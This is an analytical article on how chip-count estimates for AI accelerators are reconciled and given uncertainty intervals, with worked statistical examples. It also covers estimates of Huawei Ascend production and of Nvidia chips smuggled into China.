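SemiAnalysis cross-checks the most detailed commercial model, its *Accelerator & HBM Model*, before customers see the results. The model covers more than 85 products from 22 vendors. For each product, SemiAnalysis adds up orders for wafers, packaging and memory to find how many units could have been made, and separately tracks how many shipped. It then reconciles the two counts into one, but doesn't explain in its public description how it decides between them when they differ. A subscriber who sees only the reconciled figure can't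 treat the two original counts as separate confirmation.

De Vries-Gao warned that analysts' estimates may be biased and are hard to check because their models are private. He recommended comparing several sources to make the result more reliable. That helps if the sources' errors are independent, but several analysts who relied on the same supplier's remarks provide little more evidence than one.

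### Weighting two counts

When two counts cover the same chips and still differ, a statistician would usually combine them by precision. A standard error is the typical size of an estimate's error, and the weights use its square:

weight = 1 ÷ (standard error)²

combined count = sum of (weight × count) ÷ sum of weights

standard error of the combined count = 1 ÷ √(sum of weights)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a revenue-based count gives 2.5 million chips with a standard error of 0.25 million, and a packaging count gives 3.1 million with a standard error of 0.40 million. Each count is weighted by one divided by the square of its standard error in millions, so the weights are 16 and 6.25. The combined count is 2.67 million with a standard error of 0.21 million, somewhat more precise than the revenue-based count alone.

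These formulas assume independent errors. If both counts used the same analyst's report, their errors will tend to go in the same direction. The correlation r measures this tendency, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that always move together. With standard errors s₁ and s₂, the best share of the weight for the second count is

(s₁² − r × s₁ × s₂) ÷ (s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂)

and the first count gets the remainder. The correlation changes the result considerably:

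| Correlation of errors | Weight on the packaging count | Combined count | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 2.67 million | 0.21 million |
| 0.5 | 10% | 2.56 million | 0.25 million |
| 0.625 | 0% | 2.50 million | 0.25 million |
| 0.8 | −28% | 2.33 million | 0.24 million |

At a correlation of 0.5, the packaging count adds almost no information. Someone who wrongly assumed independence would report an average of 2.67 million with a standard error of 0.21 million, but the true standard error would be about 0.26 million.

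If the correlation is above 0.625, the best weight on the packaging count is negative and the combined count falls below both originals. This is mathematically correct. A packaging count well above the other suggests that both are too high if their errors are usually in the same direction and the packaging count's error is usually larger. But the result depends on the assumed correlation, which nobody has measured for chip estimates. An estimator who suspects a correlation this high would do better to keep the more precise count and ignore the other.

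Weighting the counts also can't correct for a difference in what they include. Averaging the original Hopper figures of 2.7 million and 3.34 million would give about 3 million, which isn't the number of chips either with or without the H20s.

### Making a whole set of estimates add up

Chip estimates also have to match totals. The wafers assigned to the different designers must add up to the wafers TSMC packaged, and the revenue from Nvidia's products must add up to its total revenue. Economists face the same problem when separate estimates of a country's income and spending don't balance. In *The Precision of National Income Estimates* (1942), Richard Stone, David Champernowne and James Meade set out a method that changes every figure just enough to make the accounts balance, and changes the least certain figures the most.

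For a simple sum with independent errors, the rule is

change in an estimate = gap to close × its squared standard error ÷ sum of all the squared standard errors

An invented example shows how it works. Separate estimates give Nvidia 380,000 wafers, Google 90,000 and all other customers 120,000, which add up to 590,000. An estimate of TSMC's total output gives only 560,000, so there is a gap of 30,000 to close:

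| | Estimate | Standard error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 380,000 | 30,000 | 366,000 |
| Google | 90,000 | 15,000 | 86,500 |
| Others | 120,000 | 20,000 | 113,800 |
| TSMC's total | 560,000 | 20,000 | 566,200 |

Nvidia's estimate changes most because it has the largest standard error. TSMC's total is also an estimate, so it rises toward the sum of the three customers' estimates. If the total were a published figure with no error, it would stay at 560,000, and the customers' estimates would together have to fall by the whole difference.

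The general method handles many rules at once and allows for correlated errors. If x is the list of estimates, V the table of their variances and covariances, and A × x = b the rules they must satisfy, the adjusted list is

x − V Aᵀ (A V Aᵀ)⁻¹ (A x − b)

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. Chip data need two extra steps. Revenue is units multiplied by price, so an estimator has to work with logarithms or an approximation. A capacity limit is a maximum and not an exact total, so unused capacity has to be one of the estimates, and it can't be negative.

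Neither Epoch AI nor de Vries-Gao describes using precision weights or this kind of adjustment, and SemiAnalysis hasn't published its reconciliation rule. Epoch AI does something similar by judgement when it divides Nvidia's chips among buyers. It chose shares that fit Nvidia's statements about its largest customers. It first kept Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at roughly 3:2:1, in line with their capital spending, and then raised Oracle's share. For the quarter to January 2026, it lowered all five hyperscalers' shares until they added up to 53%. The 1942 method would have made the largest cuts to the shares with the largest standard errors.

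Judgement may be a better choice than the formulas for now, because they need standard errors and correlations that most estimators don't publish. De Vries-Gao gives no standard error for his estimate of 3.34 million Hoppers, so there is no principled way to weight it against Epoch AI's count. Analysts' estimates of Nvidia's wafers in 2024 range from 158,000 to 192,000, which suggests an error of at least 10% either way, but an estimator would have to choose the exact figure by judgement.

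## How the uncertainty intervals are built

A 90% interval for a chip count usually starts with an estimator's judgement. The estimator reads the available price reports, picks a low and a high price that should have the true average between them nine times out of ten, and does the same for every other uncertain input. A simulation then combines these ranges into an interval for the count. The result depends on how well the estimator judged the ranges and on whether errors in different inputs, chips and quarters tend to go in the same direction.

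### From two prices to a distribution

A simulation needs a probability for every possible price, not just a low and a high. For chip prices, Epoch AI uses a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the price follows a bell curve. The low price becomes the 5th percentile and the high price the 95th, so the true price has a 5% chance of being below the range and a 5% chance of being above it. Two formulas then define the whole curve:

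central price = √(low price × high price)

spread = ln(high price ÷ low price) ÷ 3.29

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and 3.29 is the number of standard deviations that the middle 90% of a bell curve covers. For a GB200 priced at $33,000 to $42,000, the central price is $37,200 and the spread is 0.073. The errors are symmetrical as ratios, so the high price is 1.13 times the central price, and the central price is 1.13 times the low price.

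This shape suits prices because they can't be negative. It also keeps the arithmetic simple, because multiplying or dividing log-normal quantities gives another log-normal. Other common shapes treat the two ends of the range as absolute limits, so the same two prices express more confidence:

| Shape | Meaning of $33,000 and $42,000 | Central price | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 5th and 95th percentiles | $37,200 | $33,000–42,000 |
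| Uniform | Limits, with every price between them equally likely | $37,500 | $33,450–41,550 |
| Triangular | Limits, with the middle price most likely | $37,500 | $34,400–40,600 |

Until January 2026, Epoch AI used a uniform distribution for AMD's prices and a normal one for TPU prices. It then switched to log-normal distributions and reported that this had only a minor effect. The change matters most for chips with wide price ranges. For AMD's MI325X, priced at $10,000 to $20,000, the central price falls from $15,000 to $14,100, which raises the estimated number of chips by 6%. In one of its analyses of chip components, Epoch AI used triangular distributions for all uncertain inputs.

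The width of the range usually matters more than the shape of the distribution. Epoch AI got its GB200 range by widening $35,000–40,000, which it said would be a reasonable middle-50% interval. A log-normal with half its probability between those values has a 90% interval of about $31,800 to $44,000. Epoch AI chose a narrower range, which puts 64% of the probability between $35,000 and $40,000 and is therefore too narrow to match its own description of the evidence.

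The wider price range would have changed the result of an actual test. Nvidia's total of 3 million Blackwells is just above 2.97 million, the sum of the upper ends of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. If the GB200 price range had been $31,800 to $44,000, and the GB300 range had been widened to match, that sum would have been about 3.1 million, above Nvidia's total.

An interval also needs a stated percentage, because a reader who mistakes an 80% interval for a 90% one will think the estimate more precise than it is. Epoch AI's data-centre estimates generally have 80% intervals that run from the estimate divided by 1.5 to the estimate multiplied by 1.5. For Amazon's site in Mississippi, estimated to have about 320,000 Trainium2s, that gives 213,000 to 480,000. The 90% interval for the same site is 190,000 to 540,000.

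### One quarter by hand

Suppose a company reports $20 billion of accelerator revenue, one chip brought in 70–80% of it, and that chip sold for $33,000 to $42,000. These numbers are invented, but they resemble a quarter of Blackwell sales. The central share is √(70% × 80%), or 74.8%, and its spread is 0.041. The central estimate is

$20 billion × 74.8% ÷ $37,200 = about 402,000 chips

A Monte Carlo simulation finds the interval by repeating this calculation with random inputs. In one run, the price might be one spread above its central value, at $40,100, and the share half a spread below its own, at 73.3%. That run gives 366,000 chips. The ends of the interval are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results from 10,000 runs.

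When every input is log-normal and the errors are independent, there is a shortcut:

spread of the count = √(0.073² + 0.041²) = 0.084

Dividing and multiplying the central estimate by e^(1.645 × 0.084), or 1.148, gives a 90% interval of 350,000 to 461,000 chips.

Multiplying the extremes gives a wider range. The lowest share and the highest price give 333,000 chips, while the highest share and the lowest price give 485,000. The count usually reaches either end only if both inputs are far off in directions that push it the same way. The chance that the share is above 80% while the price is below $33,000 is 5% × 5%, or 1 in 400. The range from 333,000 to 485,000 is really a 97.5% interval. The exaggeration grows with the number of inputs, and with four equally uncertain ones the range is about twice as wide as it should be.

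The shortcut also shows that the price deserves more research than the revenue share, because it accounts for about 77% of the squared spread. Knowing the exact price would shrink the interval to 376,000–430,000, while knowing the exact revenue share would shrink it only to 356,000–454,000.

The simulation's randomness has little effect on the interval. Repeating all 10,000 runs would typically move each end by about 0.2%, or several hundred chips.

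### Adding up four quarters

The central estimate for four such quarters is about 1.61 million chips. The interval depends on whether the errors repeat from one quarter to the next:

| Errors across quarters | 90% interval for the year |
|---|---|
| All independent | 1.50–1.73 million |
| Same price error every quarter, independent share errors | 1.42–1.82 million |
| All the same every quarter | 1.40–1.85 million |

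Independent errors partly cancel, because a quarter that is too high tends to offset one that is too low. Errors that repeat don't cancel, so the year is as uncertain, in percentage terms, as a single quarter. For n similar quarters, the general formula is

spread of the total = spread of one quarter × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n)

where r is the correlation between the errors in any two quarters. If only the price error repeats, r is 0.77, the price's part of the squared spread.

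The middle row is probably the most realistic for Nvidia. Estimators use the same few price reports for every quarter, so a mistake in the price will persist. Errors in the revenue share are more likely to differ from quarter to quarter, because Nvidia comments on its product mix each time it reports results.

Epoch AI doesn't state in the written methodology for its sales estimates which errors the model shares between quarters. For its ownership estimates, it leaves most of the explanation of its uncertainty modelling to the published code. Readers can still find part of the answer in Epoch AI's documents and tables.

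In its data on chip performance per dollar, Epoch AI uses one price per chip for all quarters, except for the H100 and H200, whose price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. An error in one of the fixed prices therefore affects every quarter equally.

In the January 2026 sales table, Epoch AI also treats errors as shared when it converts fiscal quarters to calendar quarters. It appears to split the 5th and 95th percentiles between calendar quarters by number of days, as it does the medians, so a calendar quarter that combines two fiscal quarters gets the interval it would have if both errors moved together. Applying this rule backwards from the B300 figures for the last two quarters of 2025 gives an interval of 182,594 to 253,873 for the second quarter of that year, close to the table's 182,592 to 253,869.

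Huawei's four quarterly rows for 2024 are identical because each is an annual estimate divided by four. Treating their errors as independent would make the annual interval half as wide as it should be.

Errors can also be shared between chips. Epoch AI estimated the GB300's price by adding a premium of 10–20% to the GB200's price, and assumed that errors in the premium were independent of errors in the GB200 price. The two prices still have a correlation of about 0.94 because one is calculated from the other. A simulation that drew the GB300 price separately from its range of $38,000 to $49,000 would leave out this correlation. For the 2.54 million Blackwells that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia had sold by October 2025, price errors alone give an interval of about ±13% with the correlation and ±9% without it.

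### Product shares that must add up to 100%

If an estimator draws each product's revenue share separately, the shares will rarely add up to 100%. Estimators usually correct this by dividing each share by the total. Epoch AI does this to estimate when AMD finished the accelerators it still had in stock. Epoch AI assigns central shares of 20%, 35% and 45% to three successive quarters. If one run drew 25%, 45% and 60%, the total would be 130%, and dividing by it would give 19%, 35% and 46%.

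The division makes the ranges slightly narrower than the ones the estimator chose. If the estimator gives one chip 70–80% of revenue and another 20–30%, the adjusted intervals are about 71–79% and 21–29%. The division also means that when one product's share is too high, the others are too low on average.

These opposite errors partly cancel when the chips are added up, so the total is much less sensitive to the revenue split than either chip's count is. Suppose the remaining revenue in the invented quarter came from Hoppers at a central price of $25,700. Raising the Blackwell share of revenue from 70% to 80% adds 54,000 Blackwells and removes 78,000 Hoppers, so the total falls by only 24,000.

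Epoch AI's projection of TPU deliveries for the first quarter of 2026 doesn't seem to account for how errors in the v7 and v6e counts are related. The interval is 232,000 to 399,000 for the v7 and 29,000 to 229,000 for the v6e. The interval for the total, 261,000 to 628,000, comes from adding the two lower ends and the two upper ends. That is right only if both counts are always too high or too low together. An error in Google's total payment would push both counts in the same direction, but an error in the product mix would push them in opposite directions. If the errors were independent, the interval for the total would be roughly 313,000 to 573,000.

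### Why a year can be easier to estimate than a quarter

Some errors only move chips between quarters. If each quarter has about 400,000 chips and an estimator dates 30,000 of them one quarter too early, the estimate for the earlier quarter is about 7% too high and the next is about 7% too low, but the total for the year is correct.

AMD, for example, gave a rough total for its 2024 accelerator revenue but a figure for only one quarter. Epoch AI estimated the others, including about $0.7 billion for the first quarter. If the true first-quarter figure was $0.9 billion, the estimate was 22% too low. The other quarters would have to total $0.2 billion less to keep the total for the year the same.

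Epoch AI trusts its annual component figures more than its quarterly ones for similar reasons. The quarterly figures depend on the manufacturing lag, how supply grew within the year, and when Nvidia built the chips in its year-end inventory. Epoch AI assigns 85% of Nvidia's finished goods to the last fiscal quarter. These goods included about 550,000 Blackwells by the calculation in the previous section, so moving ten percentage points to an earlier quarter would shift about 55,000 chips without changing the total.

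A longer period does not reduce the error from a wrong price, however. If the assumed price is 10% too high in every quarter, the annual count is off by the same percentage as the quarterly counts.

Epoch AI found that the computing power sold each quarter grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The interval comes from fitting a line to the quarterly estimates, and it measures how closely they follow the line. It doesn't include the uncertainty in each estimate. If every estimate is too high by the same percentage, the growth rate is unaffected. But if the assumed price is too high only for the newest chips, the estimates for recent quarters will be too low, and so will the growth rate.

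### Errors that no simulation includes

A simulation varies the inputs the estimator selects, within ranges the estimator sets, and treats everything else as certain. CoreWeave's interval of only 3% either way, for example, reflects three sources of uncertainty but not the possibility that the company bought an unusual mix of chips.

The intervals don't account for errors in what is being counted. If a company's revenue includes servers or other products that the model treats as GPUs, the simulation will produce an interval around the wrong quantity, however many runs it uses.

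The structure of the calculation can also be wrong. The earlier version of Epoch AI's component shares assumed a lag of 16 weeks for logic dies. This is outside the later version's range of 8 to 14 weeks, mainly because Epoch AI now counts a wafer when TSMC finishes it instead of when TSMC starts it. The range covers uncertainty about how long production takes, but not about which moment to count from.

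Epoch AI drew every input independently in that earlier version, although some of the inputs probably have related errors. B200 and B300 dies share a manufacturing process, for instance, so if the assumed yield is too high for one, it is probably too high for the other. Drawing the yields separately lets errors cancel that would not cancel in reality, which makes the interval for the total too narrow.

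Coding mistakes are the hardest errors to allow for. The pricing bug in Epoch AI's Nvidia code lowered the chip counts, but the simulation's intervals did not account for it. Epoch AI's ownership data double-counted Oracle's chips, which added about 1 million H100-equivalents to the total, even though the correct total was already available in the sales dataset. Checking that the two totals matched would have caught this mistake, which a wider price range would only have hidden.

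### What revisions reveal

Revisions give some idea of how large these missing errors are. In January 2026, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about which TPUs Google bought and when, based on feedback from experts. The estimated number of TPUs rose by 5%, their cost by 3% and their total computing power by 36%, so the average TPU in the new estimate was 29% more powerful. Google's spending limits how far the estimated number of chips can change, but it limits their estimated speed much less.

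A single margin of error for "TPU shipments" would have been misleading. An interval of 10% either way would have easily covered the revision in units but fallen far short of the revision in computing power. Estimates of computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, need their own interval because they depend more heavily on the product mix than unit counts do.

In two other revisions, either the new estimate fell outside the old range or the old estimate fell outside the new one. Epoch AI originally put Broadcom's margin on TPUs in fiscal 2023 at 65–75%, then lowered it to 55–70%. The midpoint of the new range, 62.5%, is below the bottom of the old one. At a given manufacturing cost, reducing the margin from 70%, the old midpoint, to 62.5% lowers the price by 20%, so the same payment buys 25% more chips. Epoch AI also first assumed that half of Nvidia's unfinished chips had reached the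 packaging stage, which is below its later range of 55–82%.

The results for component use changed less. The four largest designers' shares of logic wafers and CoWoS packaging capacity each fell by a few percentage points from one version to the next, so both versions lead to the same conclusion, that accelerators used most of the packaging capacity but few of the logic wafers.

Revisions are a biased sample, because estimators revise the figures in which someone has found a problem. Using them to estimate error rates overstates how often a typical figure is wrong, but it also misses errors that nobody has noticed.

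One way to test the intervals is to count how often the true value falls inside them. Well-calibrated 90% intervals should miss one time in ten. Of the three company totals that can be compared with Epoch AI's ranges, the Blackwell total fell just outside and the Trainium2 total far outside. If the ranges were sound 90% intervals with independent errors, two or more misses in three would happen about 3% of the time. This suggests that the ranges are too narrow, but three cases are too few to establish it. Also, the original Trainium2 estimate, which Amazon's figure contradicted, came with a rough range instead of a stated 90% interval.

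### How estimators report uncertainty

Epoch AI publishes 90% intervals "when feasible" and describes most of them as spanning a factor of roughly two. The January 2026 table from Epoch AI shows how much they vary:

| Chip and quarter | Median | 90% interval | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200, first quarter of 2025 | 521,000 | 444,000–609,000 | 1.4 |
| Google TPU v6e, third quarter of 2025 | 729,000 | 563,000–921,000 | 1.6 |
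| Google TPU v7, third quarter of 2025 | 51,000 | 24,000–78,000 | 3.3 |
| AMD MI250X, second quarter of 2024 | 6,600 | 1,400–12,300 | 9.0 |
| Amazon Trainium2, third quarter of 2025 | 575,000 | None | – |

Chips that made up a small and uncertain part of a company's sales have the widest intervals. An interval's shape can also suggest the main source of uncertainty. The B200's median is about 1.17 times the low end, and the high end is about 1.17 times the median, a pattern that log-normal price errors produce. The TPU v7's interval extends 27,000 chips above and below its median, which suggests that most of the uncertainty comes from its share of production.

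Trainium2 has no interval even though Epoch AI had the least confidence in its Amazon estimates. A missing interval can therefore mean the uncertainty was too large or too poorly understood to model. The table has intervals for Huawei's chips, but Epoch AI calls them "relatively unprincipled" and warns readers not to take them too literally. Epoch AI publishes no intervals for total chip costs.

Many other estimates have no ranges, including Omdia's counts of each large customer's Hoppers and de Vries-Gao's Hopper total. Press coverage often omits the ranges that do exist. In January, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a total of more than 15 million. Epoch AI's later total for the end of 2025 is about 20 million. The increase comes partly from covering more months and partly from revisions, but the two totals alone don't show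 how much comes from each.

Too many digits can also suggest false precision. Epoch AI leaves many figures unrounded because this makes their sums slightly more accurate, and it warns that the figures aren't precise. An estimator who quotes one of them should round it, because the last three digits are meaningless when the interval is more than 100,000 chips wide.

Anyone who quotes an interval should give its percentage and the date of the version, since Epoch AI updated its sales data as recently as 24 November 2026. They should also state what the count includes, which inputs the estimator varied, and whether the estimator adjusted the model to match a company's disclosure. Users who want to add several rows need to know how the rows' errors are related. Publishing the individual simulation runs would solve this by letting users add the rows within each run and read the interval for any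 total directly.

For the invented quarter, a usable statement might read: "The company sold about 400,000 packages of this chip worldwide from February to April, with a 90% interval of 350,000 to 460,000. The interval covers errors in the chip's price and its share of revenue, which we treat as independent. We treat reported revenue as exact and do not allow for mistakes in the model. For the total of four such quarters, the interval is 1.42 million to 1.82 million, because the same price error would affect all of them."

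## Huawei's chips and smuggled chips, where estimates differ several-fold

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI accelerators, doesn't publish how many Ascend chips it makes or how much revenue they bring in. Estimators therefore can't divide revenue by price, and their totals for 2025 range from 200,000 to over 800,000 chips. Smuggled Nvidia chips are hard to count because Nvidia's accounts include the revenue from them but don't show that they ended up in China. Estimators instead use court documents, press investigations and customs records.

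### Ascends in 2025

The lowest figure comes from the US Commerce Department. In June 2025 its under secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). In a longer quotation in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, he put Huawei's "production capacity" "at or below 200,000".

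Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also gave the figure of 200,000, but TrendForce reported that he applied it to all of China's advanced chips, including those in smartphones. That can't be right, because Huawei sells tens of millions of phones and has their processors made on the same kind of production line. It makes more sense to test Kessler's version.

Other estimates are three to four times higher. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports a forecast by the bank Mizuho. In their study of Huawei, Patel and colleagues estimate shipments of 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly the older 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the newer 910C. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cites people familiar with Huawei's plans. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* identifies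 them as Bloomberg's sources.

| Source | What it counts | Figure for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, in Bloomberg Law | Ascend production capacity | 200,000 at most |
| Bloomberg's sources, in Gulf News | 910Cs only | 300,000 |
| Mizuho, in TechNode | Shipments of the 910A, 910B and 910C | 700,000 |
| *Wall Street Journal*, in TrendForce | Deliveries of the 910B and 910C | Over 800,000 |
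| Patel and colleagues | Ascends shipped | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | Ascends produced | 800,000 |

Only Epoch AI's figure dates from after the year ended. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls 800,000 "double the highest public estimates", which is hard to reconcile with the estimates in three of the other rows.

### Dies that Huawei already had

Shipments are normally lower than production capacity, but here the low figure is for capacity and most of the high ones are for shipments or deliveries. The low and high figures can both be right if Huawei was building accelerators from stockpiled dies.

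According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, use a range of 2 million to 3 million. Each 910C contains two dies, and they assume that 75% of packages survive assembly, so their range would yield 750,000 to 1.125 million 910Cs.

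Those dies could have supplied almost all the AI chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. The chips Patel and colleagues count for 2025 required about 1.46 million dies, since a 910B uses one and a 910C uses two. The chips they count for 2024 required 510,000 to 760,000, depending on how many were 910Cs. If a quarter of packages failed, Huawei used 2.6 million to 3 million dies over the two years, about as many as it got from TSMC.

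A physical examination supports this account. The House Select Committee on China (2025) cites TechInsights' finding that the key parts of the 910C came from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. Taking apart a few chips can't establish what share of all 910Cs used foreign parts, but it does show that Huawei's shipments weren't limited to what Chinese manufacturers could produce.

Kessler's figure could therefore be correct for accelerators with dies made in China by Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the country's largest contract chipmaker. But Patel and colleagues think 200,000 is far too low even for SMIC. They expected it to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, more chips than Huawei had the memory to finish.

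The two views imply that the 910C would take about 3% or 19% of SMIC's advanced wafer capacity. A 910C die measures about 665 square millimetres, so roughly 80 fit on a wafer. If Mizuho's 30% yield for the 910C is the share of dies that work, each wafer supplies about 24 working dies. Making 200,000 910Cs would then take about 1,400 wafers a month, while the output that Patel and colleagues expected would take about 8,700. The shares are based on their estimate that SMIC's advanced capacity would be 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025.

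SMIC could physically have done either. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that SMIC gave Ascends a relatively small share because phone processors were better business. The House committee also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from November 2025 that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity in Huawei's favour. The report suggests that advanced wafers were scarce but also that Huawei's share was rising, so the dispute over SMIC remains unresolved.

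### Packages, dies and finished chips

Mistaking dies for packages can change a count by a factor of two at most, so it can't explain a fourfold gap. But converting dies to packages does help reconcile Bloomberg's figures with Mizuho's. Bloomberg's sources said that Huawei would have up to 1 million Ascend dies in 2025. The 300,000 910Cs would use 600,000 of them, at two dies each. If the other 400,000 went into one-die 910Bs, the total would be 700,000 accelerators, which matches Mizuho's forecast.

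The match may be partly luck. According to SemiWiki, Bloomberg's die figures include inventory, so some of the million may not have reached a customer in 2025. Huawei had also said only that it was ready to sell 200,000 of the 910Cs, with about 100,000 more reserved for its own cloud business and possibly some state projects.

Patel and colleagues estimate more than twice as many 910Cs as Bloomberg does, and their total requires 46% more dies. The two unit totals differ by only 15%, but the difference in computing power is larger. Epoch AI compares the 910C with the H100 at 16-bit precision, because the 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit calculations. By that measure, a 910C has about 0.81 times the computing power of an H100, and a 910B has about half as much as a 910C. Bloomberg's estimate then comes to roughly 405,000 H100-equivalents, and Patel and colleagues' estimate comes to roughly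 590,000.

Growth rates also depend on whether one counts chips or dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that shipments rose by 59% from 2024 to 2025, but the number of dies rose two- to threefold because the mix shifted toward the 910C, which has two dies.

### Memory as the limit

Every Ascend sold in 2025 also needed HBM, and most of it came from the foreign stacks that Chinese firms had stockpiled. Patel and colleagues put that stockpile at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight per chip. Epoch AI starts from the same number and estimates what remained at the end of 2025:

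| Step | Memory |
|---|---|
| 13 million stacks of 16 GB, with 80% going to Huawei | 166 million GB |
| Used in 300,000 910Bs (64 GB each) and 610,000 910Cs (128 GB each), at an 80% packaging yield | 122 million GB |
| Left for 2026 | 45 million GB |

The remaining memory would make about 280,000 more 910Cs. So there was enough memory for 800,000 Ascends in 2025, but not for much more than a million.

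The same arithmetic makes 200,000 an unlikely total. If Huawei had finished only 200,000 910Cs in 2025, it would have used about 32 million GB of HBM and started 2026 with enough for roughly 800,000 more. Yet Epoch AI believes Huawei designed half of its 2026 chips around a slower kind of memory because HBM was scarce. This evidence is only suggestive, since Huawei could have chosen the design in anticipation of a shortage, and the old HBM stacks don't fit its newest chips.

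Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 and the 805,000 from Patel and colleagues depend on the same figure for the memory stockpile, so they do not independently confirm each other. If the stockpile was actually 9 million stacks, Huawei would not have had enough memory for the production in the table.

### What later evidence has settled

Huawei still hasn't published a unit count for 2025. The teardown and the memory arithmetic make a total of 700,000 to 800,000 much more likely than 200,000, but the number of 910Cs in that total could be from 300,000 to 650,000. Evidence from data centres is only starting to appear. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a November 2026 study that put the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, but one site isn't enough to determine a national total.

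Forecasts for 2026 vary as widely as those for 2025 did:

| Source | Figure for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 910Cs from Chinese-made memory |
| Bloomberg's sources, in IEEE ComSoc | 600,000 910Cs, and up to 1.6 million dies of all types |
| Estimate behind a White House decision, in the House Select Committee on China's letter | Capacity for "a few million" 910Cs |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million Ascends of all types |

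Patel and colleagues predicted that China would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025 unless it smuggled in more memory. Epoch AI expects nearly twice as many, though both expect little Chinese-made HBM. Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's forecast use it. Another 750,000 use slower memory, which Patel and colleagues had considered unsuitable for leading models, and 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

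Epoch AI notes that its total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units. All the chips in Epoch AI's mix have two compute dies, so the total implies 3 million dies, almost double Bloomberg's 1.6 million. Huawei may have raised its plans since Bloomberg's report. But if the *Journal*'s "units" were dies, its figure would be close to Bloomberg's, and Epoch AI's estimate would be about twice either one.

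### Smuggled chips, counted from alleged cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate covers hardware that physically moved to China, not foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Adding it to a world total would count these chips twice, because Nvidia's sales figures already include them.

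Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China. Epoch AI made one estimate from evidence of the first step, which it calls diversion, and another from evidence of the second, which it calls resale.

For diversion, it gathered allegations from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, neither proven in court, make up 89% of the computing power:

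- A US indictment accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. It says explicitly that $510 million worth reached China, and Epoch AI reads other passages as meaning at least half. It uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.
- Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia found equipment equal to about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 are a residual and may not be in China at all, so Epoch AI uses a range of zero to 50,000.

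The calculation then corrects for false reports and for cases that nobody has discovered:

smuggled total = alleged chips that reached China × accuracy of the reports ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI puts accuracy at 61% to 94%, with a median of 80%. Taking the middle of the range for each of the two large cases and all of the smaller ones gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents, or 150,000 after the correction for accuracy. The result then depends mainly on the detection rate:

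| Share detected | Smuggled total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 24.5% | 620,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation has a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone would produce most of that width. The main text gives the rate as 10% to 80%, but a note gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The simulation probably used the note's range, because 24.5% is the geometric mean of 10% and 60%.

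No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI drew on the rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that investigators detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but there are so few cases that a single allegation has a large effect on the estimate. Leaving out Megaspeed lowers it from 620,000 to about 440,000, and counting all 50,000 of Megaspeed's missing GPUs raises it to about 800,000.

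C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, counts only chips named in six months of government records, with no such correction, and says its findings "almost certainly understate" the total. Its count is easier to defend, but it can't be compared with an estimate of all smuggling.

### Smuggled chips, counted from sellers

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the chips each sells in a year, then allows for smuggled chips that don't go through these sellers. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year (95% range). It also assumes that 57% to 96% of smuggled chips go through such sellers, with a median of 82%.

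The range of 204 to 12,000 chips per seller is so wide that the estimated total depends heavily on which average is used. If the volumes are log-normal, the median seller handles about 1,560 chips, but a few very large sellers raise the mean to about 2,700. With 75 sellers and the 82% share, the total is 144,000 chips using the median and 247,000 using the mean.

The interval depends on whether sellers' volumes move together. Epoch AI treated part of the variation as common to the whole market and part as specific to each seller.

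It split 2025 into three periods because the temporary US ban on H20 sales encouraged smuggling from April to July. It gave all three periods a shared error so that the split wouldn't narrow the uncertainty interval for the year.

The resale model doesn't clearly account for chips that are sold more than once. If one broker sells to another, multiplying sellers by sales counts the same chip twice. Double counting could be one reason the model's median estimate, about 700,000 H100-equivalents, is higher than the diversion estimate. Epoch AI attributes the difference to the small chance of extremely large totals when the number of sellers and their volumes are both high.

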